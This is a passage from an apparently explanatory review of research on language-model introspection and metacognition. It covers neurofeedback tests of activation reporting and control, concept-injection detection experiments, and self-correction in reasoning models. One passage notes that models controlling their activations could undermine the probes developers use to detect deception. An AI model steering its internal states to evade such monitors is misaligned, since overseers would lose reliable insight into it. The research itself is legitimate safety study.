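Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control only a small part of their activations, which they call the "metacognitive space". To estimate its size, they calculated the ratio of a prompt's effect on its target component to its average effect across components. This ratio was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512, so they put the number of controllable dimensions between 32 and 128. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so the controllable dimensions would be at most about 3% of the total.

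This estimate is rough because the researchers tested only seven components, none of them between the 32nd and the 128th, and a ratio of 1 is a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. Another result makes it doubtful that the models were controlling the chosen direction itself. For early components, prompts that targeted a component usually moved it less than prompts that targeted other directions did. If a model could identify a direction from the labels and push its activations along it, we would expect the opposite.

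### What the words alone reveal

A model could also do well on all three tasks through ordinary pattern-matching, without using any information about its activations. If most of the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts, it can label other kind acts 1, or write about a kind act when it has to imitate that label.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation for the reporting task in two ways. For the principal components, they trained a classifier on the model's input embeddings, which are the numbers the model looks up for each token before its first layer. They averaged the embeddings over each sentence, so the classifier could use which words were present but not their order. With the same number of examples, the classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, and it was almost perfect for the first component.

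For the morality direction, the researchers randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before fitting the logistic regression. The resulting direction is as precisely defined as the original but has no meaning. A system that could read its own activations could in principle still learn to predict which side of the median a sentence falls on. But the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. The results for Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen 2.5 model were similar.

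The first result shows that the reporting task doesn't require privileged access, because an outsider with a word list could do it equally well, but it doesn't show how the models did it. The second result is stronger evidence that they relied on meaning, but it also fits a weaker version of the original claim, in which models have access to only a few meaningful directions and so would fail this test too. A direction fitted to random labels may explain little of the variance, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models are bad at reporting directions that do. However, an ability to classify sentences is enough to explain the results without assuming even this limited access.

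Ji-An and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that they weren't claiming to have found abilities beyond those models show when they learn other tasks from examples. They thought the advantage of neurofeedback was that researchers could specify exactly which internal process a model has to monitor. But if the words predict the label equally well, the model can succeed without monitoring that process.

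### Reporting competing beliefs

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) describe a related experiment in which the words seem less likely to reveal the labels. They gave models questions that contained false information. One prompt stated that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, and then asked who manufactured it. The model had to choose between the true answer, Nissan, and the false answer, Fiat.

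The researchers measured how strongly each answer was present in the model's activations while it reasoned about the question. They copied an activation into a separate run of the model, where it replaced the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Fiat, they counted that activation as containing Fiat. The "belief dominance" of an answer is the share of activations, across layers and tokens, that contain it:

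belief dominance = activations that contain the answer / all activations tested

They sorted these values into low, medium and high. They then gave the model 30 labeled questions, ten for each level, and had it predict the labels of other questions. As before, they didn't explain in the prompt what the labels meant.

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right on 42% to 54% of the factual questions, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second set of questions, about which person or thing a pronoun refers to, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time and Llama did no better than chance.

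Singh and colleagues then trained a classifier on the input embeddings of just two names from each factual question, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat". It had no other information about the prompt and no indication that the prompt contained a false claim. It still did at least as well as the models:

| Model and answer | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% |
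| Llama, rival answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, rival answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifier picks up on how common the names are. A model has probably learned more about a famous subject, so a false claim about that subject may influence it less. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier learned from about 450 questions and the models from only 30. It shows that the names contain enough information to predict the labels, but not that 30 examples are enough to learn to predict them.

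This task also differs from monitoring. The labels describe activations from an earlier run, in which the model reasoned its way to an answer. The model predicts a label without having done that reasoning, so it is forecasting how strongly an answer would feature in its reasoning rather than reporting its current state.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran a second experiment whose results are harder to explain with the classifier. Without changing the text, they added an activation containing the rival answer to the model's activations while the model read the rest of the question. If the predictions depended only on the text, they should have stayed the same, but Gemma predicted "high" for the rival answer on 47% of factual questions, up from 17%, and "high" for the true answer on 23%, down from 35%. Llama's predictions shifted in the same directions. On the pronoun questions, Gemma's shifts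 were less consistent and Llama's predictions didn't change.

This experiment adds evidence that the models' predictions depend on activations related to the competing answers. The predictions moved in the expected direction, and someone who saw only the text couldn't have known that anything had changed. But a model does all its processing with activations, including its processing of the prompt. Singh and colleagues point out that if a model predicts the label from the two names, changing how it represents one of them will change its prediction. Adding more "Fiat" to the activations might have the same effect as mentioning Fiat more prominently in the question. The experiment therefore shows that the activations affect the report, but not that the model can inspect them.

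### Keeping the sentence fixed

A stricter test of control would keep the text fixed, just as experiments on people keep the picture fixed. The implicit control task comes close, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* identifies a problem with it. After seeing labelled examples, a model may plan to write a sentence about a kind act. If the researchers then insert a different sentence, the activations on that sentence may still reflect the plan. The score would then change because of ordinary planning, which the model could do from the examples alone.

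The study therefore removed the examples. It told Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models to repeat one sentence exactly, turn after turn, and to maximise an unexplained score. After each turn, a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth converted the activations into a score from 0 to 100. In one condition, the score rose with the probe's output. In a second, the researchers subtracted that score from 100, so it fell as the probe's output rose. In a third, the scores were random. A model that could control its activations should raise the probe's output in the first condition and lower it in the second.

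Each session lasted 50 turns, and the models repeated the sentence word for word 94% of the time. The researchers also asked the models, outside the main conversation, to judge each sentence themselves, for example as positive or negative, to see whether the feedback had affected their judgement.

The study included 120 statistical tests, one for each combination of four models, three probes, five layers and the two measures. In 45 of them, the difference between the first two conditions was significant and in the right direction, far more than we would expect by chance. However, 24 of the 45 came from the 40 tests on sentiment, and only eight came from the 40 on truth. Qwen3 8B accounted for 19 of the 45. All the effects were small, with Cohen's d below 0.5 for the probe's output.

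The study used one-sided tests, which only detect differences in the right direction, and this makes the results seem more consistent than they were. Sixty of the 120 tests concerned the probe's output, and 24 of these were significant. But at least 11 others had published p-values above 0.995, which implies that the probe's output clearly moved in the wrong direction. We wouldn't expect this pattern from a model that could reliably control its activations.

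Some of the successes on sentiment may also have a simpler explanation. In the middle-layer results, the sentiment probe's output rose during the session in all three conditions, so scores would have risen in the first condition and fallen in the second. A conversation full of high scores may be more positive than one full of low scores, which could affect the probe's output even if the model made no attempt to control it.

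Telling the models that the score came from their activations didn't help. With that information, 38 of the 120 tests were significant, compared with 45 without it. The study concludes that these models don't reliably control their activations without help from the text, but notes that failing its test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability.

### Separating the writer from the subject

Models that succeed only when they can choose their words may still be using their activations to choose those words. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They had one model, the writer, write sentences that were scored using the activations of another, the subject. They tried every pairing of five models as writer and subject, including each model with itself.

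The writer had 20 turns to raise or lower the score, which it saw after each sentence. One session began with a fixed sentence about subcontractors that scored 61. Qwen3.5 27B, trying to maximise the score, then wrote a sentence about an ancient library that scored 78. Its next sentence, about a glowing artifact, scored 21.

The researchers calculated the score in 42 ways. Six used probes for sentiment, morality or truth. They designed the other 36 to be hard to guess from the text. These included directions among the later principal components and measures of how sharply the activations changed direction from one token to the next. They set the scale so that typical sentences scored about 50 and nearly all sentences fell within a range of 100 points. For comparison, they ran the same sessions with random scores.

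When Gemma 4 31B wrote for itself, it moved its scores 24 points in the right direction compared with random feedback. Qwen3.5 27B moved its own scores 11 points, and the other three models moved theirs less than one point. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts.

To make this comparison precise, the researchers estimated how skilled each model was as a writer and how easily its activations moved as a subject. They used only pairs of different models:

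expected effect = average effect + writer's skill + subject's susceptibility

Suppose the average effect is 5 points, a model's skill as a writer adds 8, and its activations are 2 points easier to move than average. We would expect it to move its own scores by 15 points. If it moved them clearly more than that, it would probably be using information about itself that other writers lack. None of the five models did significantly better than expected. They seem to have learned from the feedback which sentences moved the scores, as any capable writer could, even though most scores had no obvious connection to the text.

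This comparison can't detect one kind of control. A model might change how it processes a sentence whoever wrote it, which would look like high susceptibility. Baldelli and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which ten models had to repeat a fixed sentence for 30 turns. They compared sessions in which the model had to maximise the score with sessions in which it had to minimise it, again subtracting the effect of random feedback. The table shows the results of both experiments, in points:

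| Model | Free text: shift in own score | Fixed sentence: gap between maximising and minimising |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 24 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 11 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | not tested | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, OLMo 3.1 32B | less than 1 | 0.2 or less |

The other four models also had gaps of no more than 0.2 points. The two columns use different measures. The gap adds the movement in both directions, so Qwen3.5's gap of 1.8 points is equivalent to an average shift of 0.9 points, less than a tenth of its shift with free text. Gemma moved its scores by far the most when it could choose the words, but the least of the three successful models when it couldn't. This also suggests that its success with free text came mostly from writing suitable sentences.

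The small effects in the second experiment are harder to dismiss than the earlier positive results, because the text was identical in both kinds of session and the effects remained after averaging over 42 scores. In the two Qwen models, the effects appeared within the first few turns, lasted for the rest of the session, and were about the same whether or not the prompt explained the score. Gemma's effect is less convincing, because it appeared only in the last turns and, by the end, only when the prompt explained the score.

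These results matter for safety because developers use probes to monitor models for problems such as deception, and the probes would be less reliable if models could control what their activations encode.

Models may have more control when an instruction names what they should represent. In *Measuring activation control in large language models*, a 2026 study cited by Baldelli and colleagues, Kowalski and colleagues asked models to think about a particular concept while copying an unrelated sentence. In almost every model, the concept became easier to detect in the activations. This shows that models can follow such an instruction, but not that they can find out what their activations contain, because the prompt already names the concept.

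It isn't clear how the Qwen models moved their scores with a fixed sentence. Baldelli and colleagues don't claim that it was introspection, and they acknowledge that random scores might affect a model differently depending on whether it is trying to maximise or minimise them. Experiments on people often control for this kind of effect by showing some participants feedback recorded from someone else. The researchers considered replaying scores from a session with a different sentence but decided that the choice of sentence would be arbitrary. Replaying scores from many different sessions could reduce that arbitrariness. If the models moved their activations just as far with replayed scores, they wouldn't be learning from feedback about their own activations.

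## Can models tell when their activations have been altered?

In most neurofeedback tasks, a model can do well by relying on the words in its prompt. Researchers can rule this out by changing the model's activations without changing the text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a form of steering called concept injection.

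### Injecting a concept

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded one layer's activations just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a vector specific to bread:

v(bread) = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

Lindsey then added this vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the same layer while the model answered a different question. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued during the reply.

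A model steered towards bread might start writing about bread and only then infer that something was wrong. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named it correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials. None of the nine models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

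The 20% applies only to the best layer and strength, which Lindsey picked after trying many. Opus 4.1's success peaked at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It usually missed weak injections, and when the injection was strong, the injected concept dominated its reply. For example, a strong injection of "dust" made it describe a speck of dust as if it could see one. When the injection came in a later layer, the model sometimes noticed only after a slip. In one reply, it denied detecting anything, mentioned its "typical amphitheaters" and then corrected itself.

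The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies seemed to reflect awareness of the injected concept.

### Injected thoughts, text and prefilled answers

Injecting a concept might make a model process its input as if the word for that concept were in the text. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. He then asked the model, in separate prompts, which word it was thinking about and to repeat the sentence. All the models could do both well above chance, so the injected concept hadn't simply replaced the text. However, a model could name the word without recognising the concept as a thought, by reporting whichever concept was most active.

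In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected "bread" while the model read the sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to claim the answer as its own, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer didn't have this effect.

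Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to decide whether it intended an answer. The timing supports this, but those activations may not represent an intention. The injection adds the concept of bread to the model's representation of the sentence, so the model may accept "bread" simply because it then fits as a natural response.

### A bias towards "yes"

An injection could also make a model say "yes" to everything. Lindsey checked this by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often.

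Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, failed the same check. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a general shift towards answering "yes" fully explained the model's apparent detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) confirmed this across 40 combinations of layer and strength, using questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. It notes that the problem may not arise in much larger models such as Opus 4.

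Researchers can avoid this bias by asking the model where the injection was. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences, Llama 3.1 8B identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified the stronger of two injections 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the early layers.

Finding the altered sentence may be easier than it sounds. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) used a nine-sentence version of the test on OLMo 3 32B, which has published copies from every stage of training. Before training, when the model's weights were random, a probe reading the activations at the end of the prompt identified the altered sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. An injection therefore leaves a trace that spreads to later tokens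 even when the model has learned nothing.

The fully pretrained model found the sentence 90% of the time when the injection came in the first layer, but only 38% when it came six layers later. A change in the first layer is close to a change in the words, because the model has hardly begun to process them. Success with early injections is therefore weaker evidence of self-monitoring than Opus 4.1's success with injections two thirds of the way through the model.

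### Detecting a change without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the original experiment on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported 54% of injections and Llama 32%. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%. These rates exclude incoherent replies, which were common at high injection strengths.

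Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial information about the concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. On this account, the models name the right concept only because steering makes them likely to talk about it.

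Two further experiments on Qwen support this. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the concept much less if the injection was in the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, whereas right ones came up to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald's controls also showed that the detection result is fragile. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so a tendency to accept strange claims doesn't explain the whole effect, but it probably explains part of it.

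Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more information about the concept in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They used a vector to alter the activations during only the first part of a conversation, whose text was fixed. They removed the vector before asking about it, so the model had to rely on its stored activations from that part. When it had to choose the concept from a list of nine, it was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

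This shows that information about the concept survived, but not that the model recognised it as an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald point out that leftover steering alone could make the right option more likely.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that a plain question can fail to reveal the ability. When they asked one, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Some of this increase may occur because injections shift uncertain answers in general, since they also shifted answers to confusing factual questions by up to 26 points. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

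### An injection, or anything unusual?

In a test with only normal and injected trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated them with a third kind of trial, in which the researchers left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and had to relate everything to it. They tested five open models. The table shows how often three of them reported an injection when the only other option was that there hadn't been one:

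| Model | Nothing changed | Injection | Prompt about an obsession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which reproduced the Claude results most clearly, also often mistook the obsessive prompt for an injection. Qwen2.5 72B was the only model that rarely made this mistake, but it also never detected real injections.

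A model without a better option might reasonably describe such a prompt as an injected thought. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with a third option, that the researchers had manipulated the prompt. The models still failed to separate the two interventions reliably. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt" |
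|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama mistook injections for prompt manipulation almost as often as it identified them. But it answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt, so its answers carried some information about which had occurred. In the last row, Llama usually answered that nothing had happened, even though a model can detect the obsessive prompt by reading it. Some of its failure on this test may therefore come from handling the question badly rather than from a lack of access to its activations.

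These results may not apply to Claude, and outside researchers can't check because they can't alter its activations. Singh and colleagues' injections worked best in very early layers, such as layer 2 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B, so the experiments may have tested a different ability from the one in Opus 4.1.

Other evidence does support a general sensitivity to disturbance. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed activations without injecting any concept, by adding random noise or setting some values to zero. No model reported a disturbance more than 13% of the time when there was none. At the highest noise level, most models reported the disturbance at least 96% of the time.

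### How the detector works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected vectors. A group of "gate" features pushes the model towards answering "no", and these features are most active when no vector has been injected. In earlier layers, a very large number of "evidence carrier" features respond to different injected vectors and together suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes".

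The researchers tested this by changing the gates directly. Resetting them to their normal levels during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' levels from a run with an injection into one without made the model report an injection up to 25% of the time. But when they made the model begin by saying it had detected a thought, resetting the gates reduced its success at naming the concept only from 58% to 46%. Naming therefore seems to depend mostly on other parts of the model, as Lederman and Mahowald's results suggested.

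The study also gives a good reason to reject the explanation that injected vectors simply bias the model towards answering "yes". If a vector pushed the model directly towards "yes", the opposite vector should push it towards "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. But in 23% of pairs, both directions triggered detection.

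Training affects how well models detect injections. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B could tell whether there was an injection only after its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Rubin and colleagues' model could locate injections without such training, so the training may matter mainly for giving reliable yes-or-no answers. Assistant training may also hide some of the ability to detect injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate at a lower injection strength rose from 11% to 64%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%.

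Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar division of labour in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The models had to say which of ten tokens the researchers had altered, or answer "none". On average, they located 44% to 66% of injections, though the researchers had selected concepts whose injections the models located well. One group of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, affected whether a model reported a change, and another group affected which token it named. When the researchers copied in the two groups' outputs from separate runs, each with an injection at a different token, the model usually named the token from the second group's run.

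Random vectors of the same size didn't work in this task, so the models weren't responding to size alone. Opus 4.1 also needed much larger random vectors before it reported anything, and even then only in 9 of 100 trials. The detector therefore seems to respond to many kinds of disturbance, but not equally.

### What survives the objections

Even if models detect only a general irregularity and mostly guess what caused it, their reports can still depend on an internal change that nobody could discover from the text. This is privileged access, though to a fairly crude fact about the model's state. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting such a change counts as introspection if the report isn't a direct translation of the injected vector into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as such, which neither accurate reports nor success in their own three-way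 test would provide.

Even this crude access is often missing in smaller models. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions. The models' reports were no better than chance at distinguishing real alterations from sham ones (AUROC 0.5007). Yet probes on the activations of two of the models detected alterations with 75% and 96% accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but it stated lower confidence in it after a real alteration (AUROC 0.65).

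An injection also differs from an ordinary mistake. A model that gives a wrong date may be processing the question normally, in which case a detector of unusual activations would not catch the error. Macar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism they found contributes to other kinds of self-report.

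## Can models regulate their own reasoning?

A model working through a long maths problem could flag an error, go back, change its method or stop reasoning. If it does so because of a judgement about its own work, it is regulating itself. But it may instead have learned in training to write "Wait, let me check" at certain points, whether or not anything is wrong. Or a user may have asked for a second attempt, or a separate program may have cut the reasoning short.

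### Correcting an answer on request

In 2023, several studies claimed that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, review their answer, and then use the review to answer again. The table shows how often the answers were right on grade-school maths problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

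| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was right. But the wording of the prompt probably explains some of the decline in accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in maths fell from 91.5% to 88% when it was asked for "any serious problems", but only to 91% when it was asked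 to verify its answer and explain.

Some of the earlier studies found large improvements because a program with access to the correct answers stopped the model from revising its answer once it was right. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Because the program did this monitoring for the model, even random guessing on the remaining questions would have raised the score.

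Reinforcement learning later produced better results. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to make two attempts at each problem. Rewarding right answers alone didn't teach it to correct itself, because it could score just as well in training by improving its first attempt and repeating it.

Their method, SCoRe, avoids this in two stages. The researchers first rewarded only the second attempt, while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. They then rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for the second:

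bonus = α × (second attempt's score − first attempt's score)

Each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. The bonus was therefore α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and zero for repeating an answer. The table shows the results on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns are shares of all the problems.

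| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on example corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement in self-correction came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where it did this fell by 14.4 percentage points, while the share where it changed a wrong answer to a right one rose by only 1.2 points. The model also seems to have become better at choosing which answers to change, since it corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from just under 10%. If it had only learned to change fewer answers, it would have corrected fewer too. It may choose by solving the problem again rather than by finding the error.

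The prompt still determined when the model reconsidered. After every first attempt, right or wrong, the model was told that there might be an error and asked for a new solution.

### Backtracking without a prompt

Reasoning models go back over their work without being prompted to. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers in the right format. During training, the model began to reconsider what it had written, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

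Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards and also on examples of reasoning that the company had filtered and partly corrected by hand. Rewards alone can produce backtracking, but when R1 writes "wait", it may be following a pattern from those examples.

R1 usually restates the problem, works out a first answer, reconsiders that answer in a series of mostly shorter cycles, and then commits to a final one. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. R1 correctly worked out the total of 3 bolts, then reread "half that much" several times and got 3 each time. Marjanović and colleagues call this repeated re-examination "rumination".

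Rumination can also undermine a right answer. Another problem asks how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. R1 found the right answer, 720, early on. It got 240 and 480 in later cycles and was still comparing methods by the 20th.

Marjanović and colleagues argue that R1 doesn't monitor its progress as a person would, because it often expressed confidence in a conclusion and then re-examined it. They base this on reading examples, not on a measurement. R1's written confidence also may not reliably indicate what determines when it stops reasoning.

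Models also reconsider an answer more easily than they abandon a bad method. Oh and Gobet cite a finding that models seldom recover from a poor initial approach, which lowers their performance by nearly 20%. This is one reason their proposed design starts with a monitoring step.

### Do visible checks change the answer?

If removing checks such as "wait, let me verify" changes a model's accuracy, those checks contribute to its answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, although they designed their study for another purpose. They used R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, and split its reasoning into passages wherever it wrote phrases such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". On MATH, the model produced about seven intermediate answers per problem.

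At one setting, stopping the model after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 88.6% for its full reasoning. The model therefore corrected more answers than it spoiled in the later passages. But in some of these passages it tried new methods instead of checking old ones, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the checks.

Other studies suggest that much of this later reasoning is unnecessary. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find the earliest step at which the right answer appeared in three models' reasoning. That step typically came in the first third to half. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) reports that models used 5 to 20 times more computation than they needed on simple tasks, mainly because they checked and explored too much. The extra computation did not make them more accurate.

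These steps aren't necessarily wasted. The judge in *DyCon* was given the correct answer to look for, but the model doesn't have that information when it first writes the answer. A check that looks redundant after confirming a right answer might have caught a wrong one. This doesn't justify rumination, though, because a fifth reading of the same phrase is unlikely to reveal anything the first four missed.

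Checks can also do harm. Marjanović and colleagues describe a case in which R1 reached the right answer, wrongly judged it incorrect, and gave a different one. Liu and colleagues cite similar evidence that flawed reflection can reinforce a reasoning model's errors. A more direct test of whether checks matter would be to plant an error just before a check and compare the model's final answers with and without the check.

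### A signal the model leaves unused

Zhang and colleagues mainly tested whether a model's activations contain information about which intermediate answers are right. They trained probes on the last layer's activations at the end of each passage, using the reasoning model QwQ-32B and five models distilled from R1. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.82 on grade-school maths, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probes' calibration error was mostly 0.10 or less, although it reached 0.14 for one model on AIME, a harder maths competition.

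The probes worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of question. A probe trained on MATH still ranked AIME answers fairly well (AUROC 0.76), but its calibration error there was 0.28. A program that stops the model's reasoning whenever the probe's confidence reaches 90% would therefore need recalibrating for harder problems.

The researchers also found some of this information before the model had written the intermediate answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a passage and 79% at its best. But about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have scored about as well as the probe at its best. The AUROC is better evidence that the probe had found something, since always predicting "right" would score no better than chance on it.

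*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can predict from the first few tokens of reasoning whether a solution will succeed, even after balancing the problems by difficulty. The paper interprets this as models tracking their own progress, but a signal this early is closer to a forecast, since it can't reflect errors the model has yet to make.

Zhang and colleagues then used their probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B early on MATH. A program read the probe after each intermediate answer and accepted the answer once the probe's confidence passed a threshold:

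| When the program stopped the model | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 88.6% | 0% |
| Probe at least 85% confident | 88.2% | 24% |
| Probe at least 90% confident | 88.6% | 19% |

When the program cut off reasoning at the 90% threshold, overall accuracy did not fall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has information about whether its answers are right but doesn't use it efficiently. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this would be a failure of control.

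However, like Gekhman and colleagues' probe, this one had the advantage of training on labelled answers. The researchers also chose the threshold, and the model may have no mechanism for turning the same activations into a judgement. The probe could instead be detecting features of the text, such as hesitant wording or an answer that keeps recurring. A classifier given only the reasoning text would show how much of the signal is available without the activations.

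Training may also have given the model no incentive to stop. *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey of attempts to shorten reasoning, notes that the usual training methods encourage long reasoning because it tends to improve accuracy. If training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize length, another check can raise the expected reward even when the model is already 90% confident, though the extra tokens are a waste to the person paying for them.

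Other methods for stopping or speeding up a model also rely on an outside controller. *The Evolution of Thought* (2025) reports that reasoning is usually complete by the end of the first full cycle, and uses rules to detect when it is complete. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) steers a model's activations to make its reasoning terse on easy steps and slower on hard ones.

### Keeping track of length

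To decide when to stop, a model might need to know how much reasoning it has done. Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 a token limit for AIME problems. It often far exceeded the limit, without a proportional improvement in its answers. They conclude that R1 can't monitor the length of its own reasoning, and note that DeepSeek didn't train it to do so.

But Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, found information about length in two models distilled from R1. They labelled each token by its relative position:

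progress = tokens written so far / total tokens in the finished reasoning

The 500th token of a 2,000-token chain therefore had a progress of 0.25. The researchers found a direction in the last layer's activations that let them estimate this value. When they steered the model along that direction toward higher progress, its reasoning became shorter. On the seating problem that R1 had difficulty with, one of the models had not settled on an answer after 2,048 tokens. With steering, it gave the answer 720 after 806 tokens.

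Eisenstadt and colleagues argue that models maintain an internal estimate of their progress. A simpler explanation is that a model could encode how many tokens it has written and how long such problems usually take, without tracking how close it is to a solution. If problems of some type usually take 4,000 tokens, a model that has written 1,000 is probably about a quarter of the way through. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) raise this possibility about their own results in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*.

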